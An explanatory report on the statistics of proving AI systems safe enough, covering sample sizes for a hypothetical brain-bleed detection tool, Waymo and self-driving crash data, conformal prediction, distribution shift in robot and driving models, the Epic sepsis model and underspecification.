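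The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least 6 of them show one. It therefore misses the sign only if the detector fails on 7 or more images. If each image has the same chance of failure and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of that many failures. Pai finds that the detector can fail on up to about 12.4% of images and still meet the target. Pai then sets the limit at 10%, far looser than the one error in 36 million images that Lohn's calculation allowed. At 10%, the chance of missing a sign is about 1 in 20,000, which meets the target with some margin.

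The two results are not directly comparable, since Lohn counts every kind of error and Pai counts only missed signs. Pai notes that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements more lenient than they should be. A more serious problem is that the images are not independent, because they show the same sign a moment apart and a trained network always gives the same answer for the same image. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the detector either succeeds on all 12 images or fails on all 12. A detector that fails on 10% of images would then miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times what the target allows.

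Pai accepts that the images are correlated but defends using the calculation to set requirements, as long as engineers show that the finished system meets them by testing it on realistic sequences of images, rather than by relying on the calculation. This defence justifies the requirement on missed signs, which engineers can test directly, but it does not justify the 10% figure, because a detector could meet that figure and still miss far too many signs. The claim that people rely on should therefore be about missed signs, and developers can use the accuracy per image as a working target.

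Correlation between errors has the opposite effect on Lohn's calculation. If errors come in runs of 30 images, each run may amount to a single incident, so there would be far fewer incidents than errors. Neither calculation gives a reliable rate until someone measures how errors cluster in the conditions of use.

An attacker can make any of these rates meaningless. Pai defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This assumes that inputs arrive with some stable frequency, which is no longer true once an attacker can choose or alter them. The brain-scan tool could miss 0.1% of bleeds in ordinary use and 100% of bleeds on scans that someone has tampered with. Pai assumes that nothing in the image processing introduces such changes. A hospital that makes the same assumption should state it in the claim, along with its reasons for thinking that nobody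 can alter its scans.

### Human performance or an absolute target

Someone still has to choose the tolerable failure rate. They can base it on how often the people who now do the job fail, or set a target that does not depend on human performance.

For Use A of the brain-scan tool, the comparison is easy. Before the hospital had the tool, all 300 patients with bleeds waited in the ordinary queue. If one delay in 50 does harm, that meant 6 harms a year, compared with 0.3 with the tool. The comparison is harder for Use B. Suppose radiologists miss 1% of bleeds, or 3 a year, and the tool misses 0.5%, or 1.5 a year. The tool does better than the radiologists, but it causes five times as much harm as the absolute target of 0.3 allows. The patients whose bleeds the tool misses might also be different from those the radiologists miss, and might include people with large bleeds that any radiologist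 would have seen.

Bloomfield and Rushby put US road deaths at about 35,000 a year, with a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A self-driving car ten times safer would kill about one person per billion miles, which at 25 miles an hour is one death in 40 million hours. (They give the rate as 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the correct figure is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.) They doubt that the public would accept that rate. Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, said that "a ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough", because driverless cars would still kill 320 people a year in Germany. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers as widely accepted, which is close to or beyond the strictest aviation level.

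Bloomfield and Rushby's evidence about public opinion is thin. Besides Diess's remark, they cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving Cruise car, which dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city. But as they acknowledge, the company's poor initial response probably contributed to that decision, so the case does not show how people would have reacted to the accident alone.

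There are still good reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than the person it replaces. Lohn points out that human operators differ, which gives some protection against them all failing in the same way. Thousands of cars running the same model share its faults, and an attacker who finds one fault may be able to use it against all of them. Lohn also notes that safety-critical industries have had a century to design their procedures around human fallibility. A second pilot can catch the first pilot's slips, for example, but procedures designed for human error may not catch mistakes that no person would make. Replacing a person with a model that has the same error rate could therefore make the whole system less safe.

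Estimates of a new system's failure rate are also uncertain, and a stricter target leaves room for error. This reason weakens as evidence accumulates, but the risk of shared faults remains as long as every car runs the same model.

A strict target can also do harm. The National Academies warn that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation. If cars ten times safer than human drivers replaced all human driving in the United States, deaths would fall from about 35,000 a year to 3,500. Refusing to allow those cars until they were 100 times safer would lead to more than 30,000 avoidable deaths for each year of delay, assuming the tenfold estimate was correct. If a system is well measured, has little risk of shared failure and is safer than the present arrangement, it is hard to justify rejecting it merely because a machine would cause the remaining harm.

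One way to avoid the choice would be to license AI systems like human operators. Drivers pass written and practical tests, pilots and nuclear operators must also complete a minimum number of supervised hours, and all of them can lose their licences if their performance declines. Lohn calls this a promising direction for research but does not expect it to be practical soon, because the existing tests were designed for humans. A driving test relies on the assumption that someone who handles one junction well can handle a similar one, and examiners cannot assume this about a trained model.

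The hospital considering Use B therefore has to choose its own target, and should do so before seeing the test results. A tool with a 0.5% miss rate passes the comparison with radiologists but fails the absolute target, so a hospital that chose afterwards could pick whichever target gave the decision it wanted.

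## How much confidence test results can give

Once the hospital has set a target, it can work out how many test cases it needs. The calculation is simplest when a system gets through its test without a failure. Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failing, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of a single success is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

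(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For example, after 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

The 95% describes how reliably the test catches bad systems. A system that fails at least 1% of the time has at most about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so a tester who accepts every system with a clean run will accept at most about one in 20 of the bad ones. The chance that a particular accepted system is bad also depends on what proportion of the systems tested are bad.

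### Sample sizes for the brain-scan tool

In Use B, where nobody reads the scans that the tool clears, the miss rate had to be below 0.1%. (All figures for the tool are illustrative.) By the formula, the tool would have to catch 2,995 bleeds without a miss. Only scans with a bleed count towards this number, and the hospital sees 300 of them among 10,000 scans a year, so it would need about 100,000 scans, or ten years. By then the hospital would probably have replaced the scanners, and the vendor would have replaced the model.

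A good tool could easily fail this test. If its true miss rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have a 78% chance of missing at least one of the 2,995 bleeds. After one miss, the hospital would need about 4,740 bleeds in total to support the same claim, which would take nearly 16 years.

Ten hospitals could collect the scans in one year, but the claim is about one hospital's patients and its two scanners. The pooled result supports that claim only if the other hospitals' patients and scanners are similar.

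The test also depends on knowing which scans really show a bleed. If radiologists miss 1% of bleeds, as in the earlier comparison, they will wrongly label about 30 of 3,000 bleeds as healthy. If the tool misses any of the same bleeds, the test will count its answers as correct. Label errors would then be ten times as common as the errors the hospital is trying to measure, so a clean run would prove very little. The hospital would need more accurate labels, which it could get from a second reading of every scan or a check on what happened to each patient.

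Use A, with its limit of 5%, is much easier to test. With one year's 300 bleeds, the tool can miss at most 8 and still pass. By the exact binomial formula, a tool with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 8 or fewer in 3.4% of such tests, but 9 or fewer in 6.5%, which is above the 5% chance of wrongly passing that the test allows. Eight misses out of 300 is 2.7%, so the tool's miss rate in the test has to be well below 5% to show that it meets the 5% limit in use.

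A tool with a true miss rate of 4% meets the target but would pass this test only 15% of the time, while a tool with a rate of 2% would pass 85% of the time. The vendor of the 4% tool needs a larger test to show that it meets the target. Even a result of 20 misses out of 500 would be too weak as evidence, since a tool with a 5% miss rate would do at least that well about 18% of the time. With 200 misses out of 5,000, the hospital could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 4.5%.

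Showing that one system is better than another usually takes more cases than showing that a single system is good enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines sets of prompts that testers use to measure how often language models give harmful answers. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a newer one 0.5%. Testing both with HarmBench, a widely cited set of 400 prompts, would detect that improvement only 18.7% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,679 prompts for each model. Yet if a model gave no harmful answers to the 400 prompts, the 3/n rule would put its rate below 0.75%. That bound applies only to prompts like those in the set, and an attacker can write different ones.

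### What driverless miles can show

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the no-failure formula to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

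That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so measuring their rates would take far fewer miles.

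| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
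| The rate is 20% below this (80% chance of showing it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them to the public. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Most of those miles came from running a taxi service, so the conclusion about testing before release still stands.

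Over those miles, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%. These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and about 3 serious crashes where they would have had 58. Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example.

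Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that their study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the study to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

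The main difficulty is counting the same kinds of crash for the companies' vehicles and for human drivers. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, while companies have had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed this in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. They read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared the number of those crashes with police records for human drivers.

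*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind people would report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers had to judge which crashes people would report, but they would have had to count about 200 for the 68% difference to disappear. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers work for IIHS rather than Waymo, but they relied on Waymo for its crash reports, which federal rules require, and its driverless mileage, which it provides voluntarily.

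Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers as a whole on surface streets in the cities where they operate. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has too few miles there, and none of its cities gets much snow. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the rate for careful, sober drivers might be much closer to Waymo's.

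The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from Tucson.com, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. A fleet with the same death rate as the national average would have a 21% chance of one death or none over that distance. The right comparison would use the human rate on local surface streets, which may differ from the national rate. Waymo agrees that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistical result on deaths.

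Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include the motorcyclist. With so few deaths, including or excluding one can change the conclusion. The 95% drop in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, unless the serious crashes that remain are unusually deadly. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. If the simulation is accurate, Waymo's software would have avoided all of them in place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in place of the other driver.

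### One failure in a billion hours

Direct testing cannot establish that a system meets aviation's strictest target, one failure in a billion hours, because it would take too long. With no other evidence, a failure-free run gives only about an even chance that another run of the same length will be failure-free. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that even this weak assurance for a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century. Under the 3/n rule, 95% confidence would take three times as long. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing cannot demonstrate such low failure rates.

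Aircraft makers nevertheless meet the target, because their checks of the specification and the code give them strong reason to believe no dangerous faults remain. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that belief with testing. In ordinary Bayesian inference, engineers estimate how likely each possible failure rate is, then revise those probabilities using the test results. In the conservative version, they can give a single number, such as 95% confidence that the system has no faults. For the remaining 5%, the calculation assumes whichever failure rate makes the prediction worst.

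Suppose such a system runs for 10,000 hours without failing, and the engineers want to know how likely it is to run for another 100,000 without failing. The worst case is a faulty system that fails about once in 42,000 hours. It would have a 79% chance of passing the test and then a 91% chance of failing in the next 100,000 hours. Allowing for this possibility, the engineers can still be about 96% confident that the system will run for the next 100,000 hours without failing. If they had no prior knowledge and treated every failure rate as equally likely, they could be only about 9% confident.

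Nearly all of that 96% comes from the work done before the test. A system with a 95% chance of having no faults has at least a 95% chance of never failing, even without testing. The test adds more to short-term predictions. After the same clean run, confidence that the system will not fail in the next 10,000 hours rises to almost 99%. But the test cannot make up for an original 95% that has no good basis.

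Engineers can reduce the testing further by extending the claim a year at a time, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. In the first year, only a few aircraft carry the new system, so the makers might need confidence in only 100,000 hours. With prior assurance, that requires 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies can complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support a claim about the next million. As the fleet grows, four such steps extend the claim to a billion hours. Each step requires that no failure has occurred and assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same.

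Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that systems with machine learning may not qualify for this method, because engineers cannot use the traditional checks to show that a trained model has no faults. Many models also have known faults. Nobody can be 95% confident that a brain-scan tool has no faults when it has missed 20 of 500 bleeds. The hospital can still extend its claim year by year. It could start with Use A, have radiologists read every scan, and count the misses until it has enough evidence for Use B. But it would have to collect all 2,995 bleeds, because it has no prior assurance to reduce the number.

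### Conformal prediction

If a model is bound to make some mistakes, it helps to know which of its answers are doubtful. Conformal prediction can add this information to any existing model by replacing its single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. Aaron Roth explained the method at the Army workshop recorded by the National Academies. A blurred photograph of a small animal might produce the set "squirrel, weasel or muskrat", which leaves the species uncertain but rules out other objects, such as a truck.

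Suppose a version of the brain-scan tool gives each scan three scores that add up to 1, one each for "no bleed", "fresh bleed" and "old bleed". The hospital wants sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. It proceeds as follows:

1. It takes 19 scans that the developers did not use in training and whose right answers it knows.
2. For each scan, it subtracts the model's score for the right answer from 1. The result, called the nonconformity score, is high when the model gave the right answer little support.
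3. It puts the 19 results in order and takes the 18th smallest as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.72.
4. For a new scan, it calculates the nonconformity score of each possible answer and keeps every answer that scores 0.72 or less.

If the model gives a new scan 0.55 for "no bleed", 0.33 for "old bleed" and 0.12 for "fresh bleed", the nonconformity scores are 0.45, 0.67 and 0.88. The set is therefore "no bleed or old bleed", and a radiologist should look at the scan soon. On a clearer scan, where the model gives 0.97 for "no bleed", the set contains only "no bleed".

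The 90% comes from how the scores rank. If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 19, the nonconformity score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places it falls at or below the threshold, so the set contains the right answer. This holds however accurate the model is. But a bad model produces larger sets, and a set that contains all three answers is always right but rules nothing out.

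The guarantee is an average over all cases, which is a serious weakness when the important cases are rare. Only 3% of the hospital's scans show a bleed. If the set for every scan contained only "no bleed", the sets would be right 97% of the time but miss every bleed. The hospital can avoid this by using scans that show bleeds to set a separate threshold, but it might then find the same problem among older patients or patients with small bleeds. Roth noted that such groups often overlap, and described a newer method that aims for the stated coverage in every group even when they do. Someone still has to name the groups in advance, and the coverage approaches its target only as cases accumulate.

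Conformal prediction also needs large samples. The hospital needs at least 999 scans with bleeds to set a threshold that gives sets that leave out a real bleed only 0.1% of the time on average. But that 0.1% is an average over all the samples the hospital might have drawn. For any one sample of 999 scans, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 scans with bleeds, the same number as in the simple test.

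The argument about ranks also fails if new scans differ from the old ones. After a change of scanner, the right answers might score above 0.72 far more often than one time in ten, and the calculation would not reveal it. Roth said that his newer method can tolerate unexpected changes like this. It adjusts the threshold as results come in, so the hospital would have to keep finding out the right answers, and some patients could be harmed before the threshold had adjusted enough.

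### How test evidence goes wrong

All of these calculations assume that the test was fair. One common cause of unfair tests is test data leaking into training. Hospitals often scan the same patient several times. If the developers trained the model on a patient's Monday scan and tested it on her Wednesday scan, the model might do well because it had already learned the shape of her skull. Suppose that 200 of the 500 bleeds in a test come from patients in the training data and the tool misses none of them, while it misses 20 of the other 300. The measured miss rate is 4%, but for new patients it is 6.7%. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a patient's scans in either the training data or the test data. Leaks are harder to prevent in language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions and answers.

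Reusing a test set causes a similar problem without any leak. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% has a 3.4% chance of passing the Use A test by luck. If the vendor tries 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same scans, which lowers that chance, but the vendor can also adjust each version in response to the last result, which can raise it. The hospital should keep its own set of scans, use it once on the final version, and ask how many earlier versions the vendor tested.

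Correlated cases make a test look larger than it is. If the 2,995 bleeds came from about 1,000 patients with three scans each, and the tool always gave the same answer for the same patient, the hospital would have only about 1,000 independent trials. A test with no misses would then show only that the miss rate is below 0.3%, which is three times the limit for Use B. If the answers for each patient were only partly correlated, the effective number of trials would be between about 1,000 and 2,995. Counting patients is safer than counting scans, although the same fault can still affect scans of different patients taken on one machine in one week.

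A test result also applies only to the version that was tested. If the vendor retrains the model or changes the threshold, the ten years of scans are evidence about a product that the hospital no longer uses. Waymo's 271.3 million miles likewise combine many releases of its software. The company defends this by arguing that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. The combined record is good evidence about the releases as a group, but a new release could be worse without changing the combined results much.

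Waymo could check each release separately for common outcomes. Human drivers in its areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show a lower rate. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks, provided the company did not change the software during that time. Waymo would get the result only after the release had carried passengers for those weeks, so it relies on other checks to decide whether each release is safe enough to put on the road.

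## Testing under changed conditions

The calculations so far assume that the mix of cases a system handles in use is the same as in the test. This assumption often fails even when nobody is attacking the system, because hospitals replace scanners and admit different patients. If a tool does well on familiar scans and badly on others, a larger test on familiar scans will not reveal the weakness.

### What can change

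A system may receive new kinds of input. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces grainier images, the definition of a bleed stays the same, but the training data contained no images like the new ones. The hospital has to collect labelled scans from the new machine to find out how well the brain-scan tool works on them.

Familiar cases may also become more or less common. Suppose the tool flags 95% of bleeds and 5% of healthy scans. (All figures for the tool are illustrative.) At the hospital, where 300 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, it flags 285 bleeds and 485 healthy scans, so 37% of its flags are right. At a clinic where only 30 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, about 5% of its flags would be right, and radiologists might start to ignore them. A tester who knows the results for each kind of case can predict this drop without collecting new scans.

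Finally, the correct answer for the same scan may change. If the hospital decides that small, old bleeds no longer need urgent reading, some scans that it used to want flagged should now stay in the ordinary queue. Someone then has to relabel those scans.

If x is the input and y is the right answer, new kinds of input change p(x), a different rate of bleeds changes p(y), and a new rule for what counts as a bleed changes p(y | x). One event can change more than one of these, and researchers classify the changes differently. For example, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "mechanism shift" for a change in p(x | y), the distribution of inputs that go with a given answer. The grainier scanner would be a mechanism shift in this sense.

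### Gradual and sudden failure

Lohn tested the common view that a brittle model works well up to some boundary and then suddenly fails. He altered 1,000 random ImageNet photographs in ten ways: three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch covering part of the image, and many small patches. He applied each alteration at ten strengths, from slight to substantial, and ran five existing networks on the results without retraining them.

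In most cases accuracy fell gradually as the photographs became less like the training images. Under one kind of blur it fell roughly in a straight line, then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches did more harm than one large patch of the same total area, so the amount of change alone did not predict the damage. No network was best under all conditions. Two performed fairly well under changes in brightness, and two others under noise.

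Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. The figures are the percentages of words that the system and human listeners got wrong.

| Speech | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reading aloud | 5.15 | 5.83 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94 | 4.85 |
| Indian accents | 22.89 | 22.15 |
| Real background noise | 21.59 | 11.84 |
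| Simulated background noise | 42.55 | 31.33 |

He concluded that AI is less brittle than its critics claim. His evidence about images is weaker than his evidence about speech, because he did not test people on the altered photographs. Average accuracy over 1,000 photographs can also fall smoothly even if the model's answer for each one changes abruptly from right to wrong, as long as those changes happen at different strengths of alteration. A hospital could use a curve of average accuracy to estimate how much accuracy its AI tool would lose with a slightly worse scanner, but not to identify which patients' scans the tool would get wrong.

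In more recent tests of robots, performance fell much more steeply under some changes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. They changed one thing at a time and measured the percentage of tasks each model completed. The table gives some results for three of the models.

| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Arm starts in another position | Lighting changed | Background changed |
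|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, or by as much as 75 degrees around the scene, though they call these changes modest. Newer models can have the same weakness. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes to lighting, background and image noise each lowered the success rate of a model called w²VLA by less than two percentage points, but moving the camera cut it from 88.6% to 9.8%. The loss may be repairable. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) traces most of it to the part of a model that represents space, and reports record results from new camera positions after adapting existing models.

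A driving model can have more collisions in a city it wasn't trained on. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a model trained only on data from Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Letting the model adapt during the test lowered the Singapore rates to between 0.06% and 0.47%, still well above Boston's.

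### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic, a US company that makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

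Among Michigan Medicine patients, Epic's sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold Michigan used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

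The change of hospital may explain only part of the gap, because Epic and the researchers counted different patients as having sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition imprecise because it used billing codes alone. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can score well on past records without giving any early warning.

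*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies. The lowest is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest matches the top of Epic's own range.

Epic had started work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. It did better than the old version at all four, but its results still varied considerably between them.

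| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

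These figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there, not 60%. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, and 95 had the new one.

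### Underspecification

Two models can score the same on a test and still behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on data held back from training. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in a similar way, because it has many solutions and no basis for preferring one.

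For example, one version of the brain-scan tool might recognise blood by how bright it is compared with the tissue around it, and another by its absolute brightness. Both rules give the same answers on the hospital's two current scanners, but only the first still works on a scanner that makes every image brighter.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, one of the networks that Lohn tested. The copies used the same code and photographs and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard ImageNet test they averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the altered photographs, so a developer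 could not reliably find the most robust copy by picking the one with the best standard score. The spread was much smaller for some other changes, such as brightening.

They found the same problem in a medical system. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Accuracy varied more between versions on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Some extra variation was likely by chance because there were only 287 images from that camera, but a statistical test suggested that chance did not explain all of it.

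Underspecification is different from a flaw in the data that rewards the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help predict the diagnosis in those photographs, so retraining with another seed would not remove the incentive to use them. The developers would have to change the data. If the process is underspecified, they may be able to train several versions and choose the best by testing them under changed conditions. They then need fresh data to measure the version they chose. A vendor that retrains its model should also repeat these tests, even if the data and code are unchanged.

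### Testing for foreseeable changes

Testers can begin with the harm they want to prevent and work back to the conditions that might cause it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They start with a pedestrian collision, trace it to events such as a failure to detect the person, and list conditions that make each event more likely, including rain, fog and low sun. They then give each condition measurable limits. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst category of fog means visibility below 60 metres. For the brain-scan tool, the harm is a missed bleed, and the conditions might include new scanners, software updates, patients who move during the scan, and metal clips from earlier surgery.

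The next step is to collect labelled cases for each condition. Testers can isolate the effect of a change by comparing cases that are identical except for that change. *Fail2Drive* (2026) does this by driving a simulated car through the same traffic situation with and without the change. *BLUE* (2026), which uses this test, describes 100 pairs of routes, with changes such as an animal crossing or a completely blocked road. It divides the change in score by the original score, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss. The hospital could add noise to its existing scans and compare the tool's answers before and after. It would still need real scans from a new machine, because these may differ in ways that nobody thought to imitate.

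Testers should also combine changes. When Fei and colleagues applied two changes at once, the robot model did worse than it would have if the effects had been independent.

Developers can use the same list to improve the model. Fei and colleagues retrained one model on more than 20,000 varied examples, which raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. When the arm started in a different position, the success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. They generated the training examples and the tests with the same software, so the results are good evidence that training for a foreseen change can help but weak evidence about unforeseen changes.

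### Results by group

Testers should report the results for each condition and each group of patients separately. Suppose the tool misses 2% of bleeds on the familiar scanners and 15% on a new one, and the new scanner handles a fifth of all scans and a fifth of the bleeds. The average miss rate is:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%

This meets the 5% limit for Use A, in which a radiologist reads every scan. But of the year's 300 bleeds, the tool would miss about 5 of the 240 on familiar scanners and 9 of the 60 on the new one. If the hospital started sending a quarter of its patients to the new scanner, the average miss rate would rise to 5.25% and exceed the limit, even though the tool had not changed. The hospital should therefore apply the limit to each scanner separately.

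*Diagnostic Accuracy of Deep Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* lists one product that missed about 2% of bleeds in a test on 881 scans and another that missed about 15% in a test on 9,736. The products, hospitals and patients all differed, so differences between scanners may explain little of the gap. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* found no significant link between the scanner's manufacturer and a model's errors on one type of bleed, which suggests that some changes matter little.

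Separate results for each group require more data. With 60 bleeds from the new scanner, the hospital would almost certainly detect a 15% miss rate. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, it would need the tool to catch all 60, and a tool with a true miss rate of 2% would do so only 30% of the time. Small groups can also mislead developers when they choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that if a group has only two examples in the data used for this choice, a developer who tries many settings may pick a model that got both right by luck.

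### Looking for shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason, like the ink marks, and it can make a model look robust. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions hurt performance less on average than most other changes. But OpenVLA-OFT coped with the new wording largely by ignoring the instructions. On one set of tasks, it did about as well with no instructions at all. When the researchers told it to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to carry out the original task.

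The hospital can run a similar test by covering the bleed in each scan. If the tool still flags most of the scans, it is probably relying on something else, such as a head brace that only badly injured patients wear.

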